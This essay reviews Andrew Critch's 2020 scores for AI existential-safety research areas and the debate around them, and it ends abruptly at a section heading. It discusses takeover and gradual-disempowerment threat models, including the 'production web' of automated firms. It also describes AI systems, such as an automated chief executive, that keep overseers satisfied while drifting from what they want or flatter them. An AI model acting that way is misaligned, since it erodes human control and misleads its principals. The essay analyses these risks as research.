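# Which 2020 Judgements About AI Safety Research Areas Held Up

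## What was ranked in 2020 and what each score claims

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. That harm could range from a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian to, in principle, human extinction, and some researchers focus on extinction. Choosing a subject is awkward for them because most of the fields that might help developed for other reasons, and people with other goals will use most of what those fields produce.

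Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas of AI research by how much further work in them would help humanity survive. Critch, a mathematician, was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. He posted the scores on 19 November 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. He gave the lowest score, 1 out of 10, to teaching AI systems what people want and to making them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. He gave the highest, 8, to making AI reasoning understandable and to holding people accountable for what AI systems do. He knew that his view of teaching AI systems what people want was unpopular, and apologised to anyone it offended. Several researchers disputed his ranking in the comments.

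### The report behind the ranking

Critch had formed his views during two years of work on a longer document, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). It examines how each of twenty-nine research directions might lower the risk that AI causes human extinction. The list starts with explaining one system's behaviour to one person and ends with what Critch and Krueger call human-compatible equilibria among many people and many machines.

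ARCHES gave no scores and stated outright that it was not arguing for any order of priority. For each direction, it described a scenario in which the direction helps, gave examples of existing work, and discussed how the direction could do damage. It did not screen out directions with possible bad effects, because that would have left "a very empty document". On his website, Critch described the report as very far from authoritative or final.

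ARCHES also introduced the idea of *prepotence*. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change. Prepotence requires less than superintelligence, which means outperforming the best human minds in practically every field. A system that copies itself and consumes resources too quickly for anyone to intervene would be prepotent without being generally intelligent. An economy of automated companies that no longer needed human customers would also be prepotent, even though no single system would control it.

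Critch and Krueger's distinction between research benefits and deployment benefits matters more for the later scores. Research on how one person can direct one AI system helps later research on how many people can direct many systems, but deploying the results may make many systems harder to direct. Suppose a breakthrough lets a company sell obedient systems to a thousand customers. A thousand systems, each obeying a different customer, would then be interacting before anyone had studied the effects.

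In November Critch scored research areas on his own, which the pair had declined to do in June. He used a different list, made up of ten areas in which groups of people were already publishing rather than directions he would have liked them to take. He called the scores entirely subjective and claimed "essentially zero deference" to other researchers' judgement.

### Existential safety, alignment and the human/AI settings

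Critch used *existential safety* to mean preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally grave as human extinction. ARCHES had focused on extinction itself, which is easier to define and agree on. Both are much narrower than "AI safety", which also covers the safety of self-driving cars.

In the post, *alignment* means getting an AI system to do, or at least try to do, what a person or institution wants. Specialists call trying intent alignment and succeeding impact alignment. Other writers use the word for the much larger aim of having AI turn out well for humanity as a whole, but Critch deliberately set that usage aside. He made the narrower, though still contentious, claim that a world full of systems that obey their owners is not yet a safe world. Anyone who reads the post with the larger meaning in mind will think he dismissed the entire project of making AI good for people.

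He used a third term, *governance demand*, for social or political pressure on AI technology to produce or avoid some effect on society. Two examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not lead to human extinction". Much of his scoring depends on whether a field helps engineers show that companies can meet such demands.

The post also sorts fields by how many people and how many AI systems they deal with. Labels give the number of people first, so single/single means one human and one AI system, and multi/multi means many of each. Critch and Krueger's version has four such settings, and it counts an institution as a single human if it is organised well enough to give the system consistent instructions. They doubted that single/single would last long for any powerful system, since outsiders would want a share of the control and its makers would have a strong incentive to sell copies. For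 the 2020 ranking, Critch added two settings without humans, zero/single and zero/multi, to cover fields that study machines on their own. The post labels each field with the simplest setting it applies to, so a single/single field may also be useful in settings with more people or AI systems.

### The ten areas and their scores

All scores are out of 10. The neglect scores for 2030 are forecasts that Critch made in 2020.

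| Area | Setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
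| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is the study of how to keep a system working when conditions in use differ from those in training. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents and their decisions, and draws on decision theory and game theory. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers train several agents by trial and reward in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect the others' rewards. Preference learning uses people's choices or ratings to infer what they want, in a form that can steer an AI system.

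Researchers in side-effect minimisation look for general ways to stop a system from doing incidental damage while it carries out a task. Human-robot interaction is about designing how people and machines, usually physical robots, behave around each other. Interpretability research tries to make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people. Critch favoured a strict definition, which he credited to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, under which a system is interpretable only if a person can follow its reasoning without further engineering work. A system whose behaviour somebody can explain afterwards is merely "explainable". His list of valuable papers was looser, though, and included Chris Olah's early work on looking inside trained image networks.

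Fairness researchers constrain learning systems to make decisions that satisfy some definition of fairness. Computational social choice is the study of algorithms, such as voting rules, that turn many people's preferences into one group decision. Accountability research is meant to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for the effects of machine learning systems.

The rows are ordered from the least to the most socially complex setting, and helpfulness scores tend to rise in that order. The three fields with no human in their setting average 2, the four single/single fields average 4.75, and the three that involve many people average 7. Interpretability is the big exception, as a single/single field that scores 8.

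The table has no row for intent alignment because Critch thought there was too little public technical writing on it to judge, although he wrote that alignment research in general was unhelpful for the same reasons as preference learning. Legislation has no row either. The 8 for accountability is a score for technical papers, so a new law confirms it only if those papers had something to do with the law.

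### What the numbers mean

The helpfulness score is disputed and easy to misread. Critch asked what products and services would probably come out of further contributions to a field, and whether they would help, given everyone likely to use them. This is different from asking what the field could do in the hands of somebody trying to prevent extinction. A low score can therefore mean that the results would do little for survival, or that some people would use them to do good and others to do harm. Raemon pointed out this ambiguity in a review of the post on the forum about a year later. Agent foundations, for example, scored 3, which looks like faint interest, but Critch wrote that well-aimed work there could be extremely helpful and that misuse could create forces harmful to society.

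The scale also has no negative numbers. Critch argued that progress in alignment brings forward the release of powerful systems and leaves society less time to agree on treaties about them. Taken at face value, that argument supports a score below zero, but he gave preference learning, which he discussed in the same passage, a 1. It is hard to tell from the score alone whether he thought the field was slightly useful or slightly harmful.

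Even careful readers confused the columns. In a summary for his newsletter, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah attributed the two scores of 1 mainly to companies' strong existing incentives to make AI systems robust and responsive to preferences. In Critch's scheme, those incentives bear on neglect, whereas he based the scores of 1 on what he thought companies would do with the results.

Educational value is how much a researcher who already cares about existential safety would learn by studying the field. Agent foundations has the highest score, an 8. Accountability has an 8 for helpfulness but a 3 for educational value, because there was so little technical work to learn from.

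Critch calls a field neglected when its technical progress falls short of what the world needs, rather than in the usual sense of having few people in it. A field can therefore grow quickly and stay neglected if the need is large or growing. He expected social choice to become more popular over the decade, but forecast that its neglect score would fall by only one point, from 5 to 4. Human-robot interaction was already a lively field in 2020, but he gave it a 4 because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it. He added that its 2020 score would have been nearer 3 if he had gone by the field's absolute size.

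Critch forecast that neglect would fall in all ten areas by 2030, but that it would reach zero only in preference learning and multi-agent learning. Under the definition, a zero means that technical progress in the area will be adequate by then, which is a much stronger claim than that the area will be busy.

A later set of ratings shows how much a score depends on such definitions. In the fifth post of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author rated safety problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness, the study of how well systems handle inputs designed to fool them, got the top mark for importance. It got the lowest for neglectedness, which they judged by the number of researchers, because many were already working on it. Critch scored a different branch of robustness, so the two marks conflict less than they seem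 to. The bigger difference is that Hendrycks rated each problem's importance by itself and separately discussed whether work on it would also make AI more capable, while Critch included a field's likely misuse in a single score. They were closer on preference learning. Hendrycks was also wary of training systems on people's preferences between outputs, arguing that people prefer smarter models.

### Three tests

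Critch's scores have no units or margins of error, so nobody can measure whether interpretability deserved an 8 rather than a 7. But the scores reflect expectations about events, which we can now compare with what happened over the past six years. For each field, we can ask whether its neglect changed as he forecast, whether the people he had in mind used its results for the purposes he predicted, and whether those results made AI safer.

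As a rough benchmark for neglect, we can draw a straight line between Critch's 2020 score and his 2030 forecast. He gave no figures for 2025, so the ones below are read off that line. The steepest lines fall by 0.4 of a point a year, so using the end of 2026 instead would make little difference. The last column summarizes what Critch wrote about likely uses.

| Area | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2025 (interpolated) | Neglect 2030 | Who would use the results, and for what |
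|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Companies, to model consumers well enough to sell products and advertisements |
| Robustness | 3 | 2 | 1 | Companies, to put AI into service sooner |
| Interpretability | 6 | 4 | 2 | Developers, to judge and improve their own systems; perhaps rival institutions and states, to support agreements |
| Multi-agent learning | 4 | 2 | 0 | Companies, to run fleets of fast-interacting machines |
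| Social choice | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | Technology companies under pressure over decisions that affect all of society |
| Accountability | 7 | 6 | 5 | Regulators and company employees, to decide what companies must answer for |

Counting papers or researchers will not settle whether a field is still neglected, because the amount of research needed has also changed. AI systems do far more in 2026 than they did in 2020, so a field could have made excellent progress and still be further behind what is needed. Whether a field's research has been used is the easiest of the three questions to answer, because companies publicly describe many of their training methods and laws are public.

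Whether a field made AI safer is by far the hardest claim to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. Suppose a company adopts a method that halves some kind of failure and releases its system in March. Without the method, it might have released a worse system in March, or it might have waited until the following year and released one just as good, in which case the research led to an earlier launch. The actual launch date and failure rate are consistent with both possibilities. Human survival doesn't settle the question either, since humanity would very probably have reached December 2026 whether Critch's scores were right or wrong. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of experiments that compare systems with and without a method, failures that people caught or missed, and decisions that can be traced to a particular result.

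The score table includes agent foundations, side-effect minimisation and human-robot interaction, but this report does not test their scores. Fairness has no section of its own.

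## The argument for the ranking: obedient systems do not by themselves make a safe society

Critch's highest and lowest scores follow from one argument about who would use the research. Critch thought technical researchers could help most by making it practical for governments and the public to place demands on companies. He said about half his motivation for writing the post was concern that progress in alignment would not be enough.

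### Research that companies would fund anyway

Critch expected industry to pay for robustness research without encouragement, because a company will struggle to sell a system that fails whenever conditions change. Preference learning was well funded by the advertising industry. If a new training method replaced reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, he expected preference learning for the new method to follow soon after. Extra work in either field would therefore mostly speed up the release of AI systems and leave less time for treaties.

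Critch considered two ways alignment research might still prevent extinction, and saw problems with both. First, people could treat the alignment of one system as a model for keeping AI technology as a whole compatible with human life. But that model leaves out the interactions among many people and many systems, where he expected the hardest problems. Second, somebody could build powerful, obedient systems and use them to make the world safer. Critch thought this amounted to trying to take over the world for its own good, and he didn't want to encourage lots of people to try.

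He also compared his worry with an earlier one. In 2011 he had come to believe that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would take off and create a need for alignment research, but AI researchers said it was too soon to think about that. In 2020 he expected alignment to take off and create a need for what he called "AI civility", and many alignment researchers thought it was too soon to work on that.

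The argument about funding claims both that companies would do the work anyway and that extra work would bring deployment forward. Each claim supports a low score, but they can't both hold in full. If companies would do the work anyway, one more researcher hardly changes what they can build or when they release it, and so does little harm or good. Extra work can bring deployment forward significantly only if companies would otherwise have done it later or badly, and then it might also make their products safer.

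David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, later sharpened the deployment claim in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023), which described a "ditch of danger". Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't much use. As alignment improves, the system becomes valuable well before it becomes trustworthy, which gives companies a huge incentive to deploy it too early. The company keeps the profit, while everyone shares the risk. Krueger imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. He wanted to think he would turn the money down, but he expected humanity to die out quickly if such systems existed. The argument depends on companies deploying systems before they are trustworthy, and other researchers dispute how good alignment has to be before deployment is profitable.

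### Many systems at once

Critch expected an "alignment revolution", in which companies would learn to build AI that could transform the economy and would do what each customer wanted, at least well enough for them to sell it. He thought they would find it hard to keep the technology to themselves, because selling it would bring in money and information, hoarding it would look antisocial, and politicians would be happier if technical elites shared it. Once the systems had spread, he thought, society would become too fast and too complicated for people to follow, which would make it harder for them to hold the economy accountable for keeping them happy and alive.

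Courts would struggle too, because they find it easier to define and punish harms that have one responsible party. For example, two companies' purchasing systems could each follow instructions perfectly and, by bidding against each other, buy up a town's water supply without either company having planned it. Critch called this kind of harm a multilateral externality. He thought it would be harder to prevent than harm from one system acting alone, partly because systems that have to deal with one another can give less attention to bystanders.

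Krueger made a similar point by imagining that everyone woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. He had no idea what would happen, but he doubted that existing laws and norms would still work, because people would start exploiting flaws they aren't smart enough to exploit now. If instead only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter, the danger would be an extreme concentration of power. AI that obeys its users resembles the first situation, and AI that obeys its developer resembles the second. Krueger allowed that society might adapt to widespread obedient AI if the change came smoothly enough.

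### A million operations

Critch used a short calculation to show how safe each use of AI would have to be. He listed operations that might each happen at least a million times, a number he called modest given the world's population. These included a person delegating a task to an AI system, a company putting a system to work in a new setting, and one AI system upgrading another. He also counted each hour in which AI has more control over the Earth than people do, although a million such hours would take 114 years.

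Suppose that a failure in any one operation could cause an outcome that must never happen, such as extinction. Let p be the probability that one operation is safe. If the operations are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on another, the probability that all of them are safe is p multiplied by itself a million times. To be 55% sure of that outcome, we need:

p^1,000,000 = 0.55

p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

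Each operation must therefore be about 99.99994% safe, a failure rate of roughly six in ten million. Critch let the safety level vary between operations as long as it averaged that much on a logarithmic scale. At 99.9999% per operation, the chance that all million go safely drops to 37%. At 99.99%, we should expect about a hundred failures, and the chance of having none is practically zero.

Critch did not state the independence assumption, but the multiplication needs it unless each probability already takes the earlier operations into account. Real failures would often be linked. A million copies of one model share the same flaws, and in the extreme case they are either all safe or all unsafe, so 55% safety on each operation would give 55% safety overall. Links can also make complete safety less likely, but its chance can't fall below 40%, because with a failure rate of six in ten million,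 the chance of at least one failure in a million operations is at most a million times that rate, or 60%. The 55% figure is a reasonable middle case. The more serious worry about interaction is that it could raise the failure rate itself.

Critch did a second calculation, for harms that accumulate, such as pollution, but his limit was ten times too low. To keep the total below 100 units of destruction over a million operations, the average per operation has to stay below 0.0001 units, not the 0.00001 he wrote.

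The calculation is a good reason not to settle for systems that are nearly always safe. It gives much less support to ranking the social fields above robustness, because making each system more robust is one way to make each operation safer. Critch came close to making this point in an aside about engineers who might see an operation go safely a thousand times in a controlled setting, and then need to know whether it will go safely a million times while the setting changes. He called that a robustness question and gave it as his main reason for thinking the field worth studying, but he still scored the field's helpfulness at 1 because of how he expected companies to use it.

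### Governance demands

Critch thought that present-day technical research could help most by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". Unlike consumer demand, a governance demand can come from people who aren't customers. One of his examples was Twitter's civic integrity policy, which he saw as a response to pressure from the company's employees and from society.

Researchers anticipate a demand by working out what society will want from AI companies over the next ten to thirty years and starting early on the technical problems. They legitimise it by showing that companies could meet it, so that people come to expect it as a legal or professional standard and know that others expect it too. A company fulfils the demand by using the researchers' methods to produce the effect that people asked for. This also legitimises the demand, because competitors find it harder to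 call it impossible.

The theory assumes that a law or professional standard usually has to look achievable before anyone will adopt it. Suppose legislators want every company to explain why its AI system turned down a loan. If the necessary methods are ten years away, companies can argue, sincerely or not, that the demand is unreasonable. That argument is harder to defend if the methods are a year away or already exist. Researchers who publish a working method can therefore change what legislators can demand. Critch called this the most important kind of work a computer scientist can do for existential safety. He also warned researchers against overstating how complete their solutions were, even if exaggeration would make a demand look more reasonable.

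This explains most of the high scores. Critch saw fairness and interpretability research as responses to demands people were already making. He expected people to demand next that AI benefit society and remain under its control, and he thought meeting that demand would require computational social choice. He hoped interpretability would also help rival institutions and countries reach agreements, since game theory research, some of it his own, had found that players who can partly see each other's reasoning may cooperate more easily. On accountability, he contrasted drug companies, which need certification before they can make synthetic viruses and have to admit outside auditors, with technology companies, which in 2020 could develop almost any algorithm in private.

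Feasibility is only one obstacle to regulation. A company may know how to meet a demand and refuse because of the cost, and legislators may pass a rule before anyone knows how to comply with it. Krueger pointed out that scientists had agreed about climate change for roughly forty years and that their agreement had not been enough. He still reached the same practical conclusion as Critch. He wanted safety researchers to do far more technical work to support governance, and to learn from fairness and AI ethics researchers, whom he thought his own community barely understood. Whether AI laws have in fact waited for technical research is a separate, historical question.

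### The production web

The 2020 post had no concrete story about how humanity might die out. Critch gave several in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A "multipolar" world has several powerful AI-equipped groups rather than one.

In the main story, companies start selling software that can do a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, utilities, materials and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. People get cheap goods and generous redundancy pay, so it is hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which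 people need but machines don't.

Critch retold the story with the engineers losing their jobs before the managers, and again with the banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, with the same ending each time. He called this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example was a group walking to a restaurant, where different people take the lead and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because it rewards faster production and drives out slower producers, including humans. He did not think all such processes were bad, and he endorsed a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding ways to control AI.

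Developers could intervene in the story by giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, or governments and companies could reduce the competitive pressure and deal with one another more cooperatively. Critch considered both interventions valuable and "arguably necessary". On this account, alignment is needed but not sufficient, which is a milder judgement than a score of 1 suggests.

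The story could make a stronger case that alignment is insufficient. Critch wrote that training the companies for productive business practices had left their real objectives opaque, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. Perhaps companies that served their shareholders faithfully would have stopped in time. In discussion with readers he offered a better example, in which obedience itself contributes to the damage. An automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down and competitors are gaining, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but they have no agreement to do so. The failure therefore comes from the lack of an agreement between companies,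 as his argument requires. But the example assumes that boards with extremely capable AI advisers would still fail to reach one.

### How Critch's own view changed

By June 2024, Critch had extended his warning about misuse to the fields he had ranked highest. He argued that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because people decide how to use it. A developer can ask an obedient system to help write the code for a dangerous one. Interpretability tools help developers build systems faster by helping them understand what they are building. He had hinted at this in 2020, when he said he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability if all the work in it came to serve commercial or military aims. If progress in interpretability also speeds up development, that effect alone can't justify the gap between its score of 8 and preference learning's 1.

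In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), he put the chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, and die out as a result, at about 35%. AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He saw an additional 50% chance that people would survive that period but die out after gradually handing over control of the Earth. He treated the two outcomes as separate, so they add up to an 85% chance of extinction. He expected most of the first danger before 2030 and most of the second between 2030 and 2040. These figures are his own judgements and are not based on a dataset.

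Critch's account of the mechanism had changed a little since 2021, and he now stressed what he called successionism, the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy that was leaving humans behind, and to gain power by doing so. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already accepted human extinction. Obedient AI would not protect against such people, since it would obey them too. His impression from conversations is weak evidence for such a large forecast, but the point about obedience holds even if the percentages are wrong.

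Critch also wrote that loss of control had become "much more imminent but also much less neglected" than when he began working on it in 2012. He was referring to how much attention the problem received, which his neglect scores did not measure, so the remark does not directly support his 2020 forecast that alignment-related fields would become less neglected.

Other parts of the essay fit the 2020 ranking badly. Critch was glad that people were working on obedience, because it helped with much of the first danger. If a field can reduce a 35% chance of extinction, a helpfulness score of 1 makes sense only if faster deployment cancels most of the benefit. Yet he also thought that the public release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had done far more to make people aware of AGI than all the arguments and reports combined. In that case, faster deployment had helped society prepare. His preferred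 remedy had also changed. He had started a healthcare company and wanted to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as medicine, farming and education, so that somebody would keep a commercial interest in human survival. He spent between a day and a day and a half each week on the control problem.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, made the fullest case that alignment is not enough. They argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system trying to seize power. They later presented the argument at one of the main machine learning conferences as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

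The argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. People sometimes influence the economy deliberately, through strikes and boycotts, but they have much more influence through ordinary work and shopping. If AI does the work, most people lose their main source of income and with it much of their say over what companies produce.

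States depend on people in a similar way, for taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compared a future government funded by AI profits to present-day states funded by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. An automated police force or army would also have no members who might refuse an order. In culture, AI systems could come to produce most of what people read and watch.

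"Gradual Disempowerment" argued that using a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxes AI companies and shares out the money, citizens who live on those payments lose the bargaining power they had as taxpayers, and the state gains power over them. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. All this could happen while every AI system does the job its operator gave it, so the paper concluded that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". It proposed measuring human influence, limiting how much influence AI systems accumulate and strengthening human control over institutions, but admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

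In the main reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson agreed that competition could do a lot of damage, but thought that the convincing versions of this scenario either involve misaligned AI or leave power with a few people. He argued that even if wages disappear, humans will by default still own the companies and machines. Their AI systems can invest for them, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn for themselves. People with money will also continue to decide which cultural products succeed. Davidson guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

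Davidson's best point is about the people, perhaps dozens of them, who run the few countries and companies that lead in AI. If alignment works, each of them can ask a truthful and extremely capable adviser where events are heading, and all of them have a strong reason to make a deal before they lose everything. Davidson also noted that a slow process gives people time to understand and respond to it. He added that it might be a serious mistake not to let truly aligned AI systems make decisions, since they could make better ones than people do.

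The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit and colleagues meant systems that carry out the task they are given. Such a system, if told to increase sales, may do so without warning anyone about the long-term effects. Davidson meant systems that would give their owners that warning. Companies may not aim for this higher standard if customers prefer flattery. Davidson worked through such a scenario himself and found it more convincing than he had expected.

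Even if Davidson is right, much of Critch's case still holds. Davidson accepted that market competition could take power away from nearly everyone except the owners of capital and the people who control AI. AI that faithfully obeys those owners would do nothing to prevent this, but better ways to hold companies accountable or make group decisions might. People could reasonably disagree about whether permanent rule by a small group is as grave as extinction, and so about whether this outcome would count as a failure of existential safety.

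## The argument against the ranking: getting one system to do what people want still matters most

Most of the researchers who disputed Critch's ranking agreed with him that obedient AI systems would not be enough to make society safe, but they didn't think this justified a score of 1 out of 10. Brakes alone don't make a car safe either, but they are still important. The low scores therefore depend on Critch's other claim, that companies would use better alignment and robustness methods mainly to release their systems sooner. His critics doubted this, and some argued that his highest-ranked fields would need methods from the lowest-ranked ones.

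### Systems that do things nobody wants

Paul Christiano wrote the two replies that forum readers rated most highly. He was then leading a team at OpenAI that trained language models on people's judgements of their output. Critch's list of good work on preference learning began with a paper on which Christiano was first author, so the score of 1 applied partly to his own research.

His case for alignment was that AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, and that the results could be very bad if those systems are much more competent than people. Developers who can better control what their systems try to do are more likely to get systems that try to do what the developers want, which makes those results less likely.

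This argument doesn't depend on either of the two routes to safety that Critch had considered and judged inadequate. Christiano also opposed anyone taking over the world to make it safer, but he pointed out that people could use aligned AI to negotiate or draft agreements. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, also thought Critch had missed the most promising route. People will want powerful systems for ordinary useful work. If those systems are hard to align and their failures can be catastrophic, survival requires alignment, though alignment alone isn't enough.

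Christiano could not tell where Critch thought the argument failed. Critch might have thought that developers would get this control without extra research, or would refuse to deploy anything until they had it. He might also have thought that it makes little difference whether AI does what its developers want, or that other risks are bigger. Christiano suspected that the whole disagreement came from different estimates of how large each risk was.

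He also doubted that settings with many people and many systems needed a separate science. A company or government could use the methods developed for individual users and keep settling its internal disagreements through boards, elections and contracts. AI systems that each represented one person could deal with one another in markets and democracies. Critch had worried that society would become too complicated for people to follow. One remedy is AI that is better at understanding society on its user's behalf, which Christiano classed as a single/single problem.

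Christiano called improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, and he wanted AI to become better at the tasks most useful for guiding society. But he didn't think computer scientists were the best people for this work, and the work didn't look much like computational social choice, which Critch had given a 7.

Critch replied in 2021 that giving everyone an obedient system would "turn up the volume" on what each person was already trying to do, and might only hurry an unhealthy society towards a destructive end. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, meaning that outsiders could see what a system was doing and tell that it was beneficial and fair. Without those features, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing. He allowed that an extremely well-aligned system might redesign itself to be easier to trust, because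 its user would benefit, but he did not want to rely on that. He thought systems had to be compatible with society for existential risk to fall below about 3% or 1%.

This reply identifies a real gap, since a system can serve its user perfectly while its neighbours can't check what it does. But the reply doesn't explain how developers would make a system transparent or fair. They would presumably have to train it to be, with methods much like those Critch had scored at 1.

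### Meeting governance demands with alignment methods

Rohin Shah developed this point by accepting Critch's view of the risks for the sake of argument. He asked what researchers would need to meet governance demands, and identified what he called the *specification problem*, which is how to provide a training signal that gives an AI system an incentive to behave as we want. Researchers can have the system imitate good examples, learn from people's comparisons between two attempts, or learn from corrections. Of the six preference learning papers Critch listed, Shah counted four as clear work on this problem. He was less excited about a paper on inferring people's goals when their decisions are biased, although he was its lead author.

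Shah expected that most governance demands would require companies to make their AI systems satisfy some property that people can describe only loosely, such as fairness. Engineers would first work out which behaviours have the property. They would then use a solution to the specification problem to train the system towards those behaviours, and robustness research to make sure it kept to them in every situation.

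If the public demanded that chatbots never pass themselves off as human, engineers could collect conversations in which users ask whether they are talking to a person, have people mark the honest answers, and train the system to prefer those. They would still need to know that it answers honestly in another language, or when a user has asked it to play a character. Shah expected this approach to work well enough within the decade that language systems would almost never deceive people into thinking they were human. We can check that forecast against the later history of preference learning.

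If Shah was right, preference learning and robustness supply the methods for the kind of work that Critch valued most. Critch didn't reply in the thread, but he could have defended his ranking with his scoring rule, since he expected far more people to use preference learning to sell things than to satisfy regulators. Another commenter, William_S, thought fairness and social choice would need preference learning, because people's ideas of fairness probably don't reduce to a simple formula, but he found it plausible that companies would make the necessary progress anyway. On that view, preference learning is essential but still a poor choice for an additional researcher.

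A commenter called Nisan argued that Critch's theory of regulation, which Critch had applied to fairness and interpretability, also applies to alignment. Companies have an incentive to release poorly aligned systems, which might do things that no one wants. If researchers publish better alignment methods, companies will find it harder to claim that such failures are unavoidable, and the public can reasonably demand that companies prevent them.

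Nisan also thought some tools for groups would have to build on single-user alignment. Once engineers can make a system that does what one person wants, they can try to make one that helps two people draw up a contract within limits a third person sets. Sloppy alignment might not be good enough for that. Nisan would have accepted Critch's low score if any product that passed a company's internal review and didn't immediately provoke lawsuits was sure to be aligned well enough not to end the world.

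Shah put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at about 10% if nobody worked on it out of concern for the long-term future, a less alarming estimate than Nisan's comment might suggest. His figure was so low mainly because of strong commercial incentives, so he agreed with Critch that companies had reasons to do much of this work. But he thought the remaining danger was large compared with the danger from poor governance, about which he was "a lot more optimistic" than Critch.

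### Three outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, tried to explain what the choice between the two priorities depends on. She divided AI progress into capability, *atomic alignment* (aligning one system with one user) and *social alignment* (aligning all AI systems collectively with society). In her account, if atomic alignment falls behind capability, powerful AI serves nobody and the future contains almost nothing that people value. If atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't, a small minority gains absolute power and abuses it, perhaps after wars between factions. If both keep up, the future is good for everyone.

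Researchers who want the good outcome need to know how fast each kind of alignment would progress without them, how hard each is, and whether social alignment has to wait for atomic alignment. Extra researchers should work on social alignment if companies will solve atomic alignment in time anyway, but on atomic alignment if it is hard and solving it would make social alignment easy. The worse minority rule would be for everybody else, the more there is to gain from social alignment. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should come first, and asked for detailed arguments on these points.

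Critch answered with the production web, the story in which automated companies gradually stop needing people. He wrote that failures of this general kind made up most of his probability of human extinction from AI. The story describes a fourth outcome, in addition to Kosoy's three. Each company's system more or less obeys its owners, as in her second outcome, but everybody dies, so no minority ends up in charge. The case for Critch's ranking depends heavily on how likely this fourth outcome is.

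Christiano also questioned the second outcome, asking why a group that gained far more power than everyone else would adopt a technical method for sharing it. Kosoy answered that governments might have to force companies to spread access to AI, much as states reserve the use of violence to themselves. Researchers can help with this political remedy only if their work makes the regulation easier to write or pass.

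### One system or many

In the discussion of the production web, Christiano argued that Critch had described ordinary misalignment. The automated chief executive in Critch's scenario kept its board happy from day to day while the company drifted away from what the board members really wanted, including to stay alive. Christiano considered this a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that each board knowingly gave up a little of it at a time.

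They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought that keeping humans safe and comfortable would take a tiny share of a fast-growing economy, so a company that did so would fall behind extremely slowly. Critch thought the early advantage of ignoring human values could be large enough to matter, and that companies pursuing growth for its own sake would cooperate easily. Christiano asked for a concrete example of such cooperation and was not persuaded by the answers.

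In the same discussion, Critch put at least a 10% chance on rival societies each loosening their control of AI until humanity died out, and at most about 3% on a single takeover of the world. His October 2024 estimate for an early loss of control was far higher than 3%. The categories don't match exactly, but he had come to take the danger his critics stressed in 2020 much more seriously, though he still thought the slower danger was larger.

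### When does a company launch?

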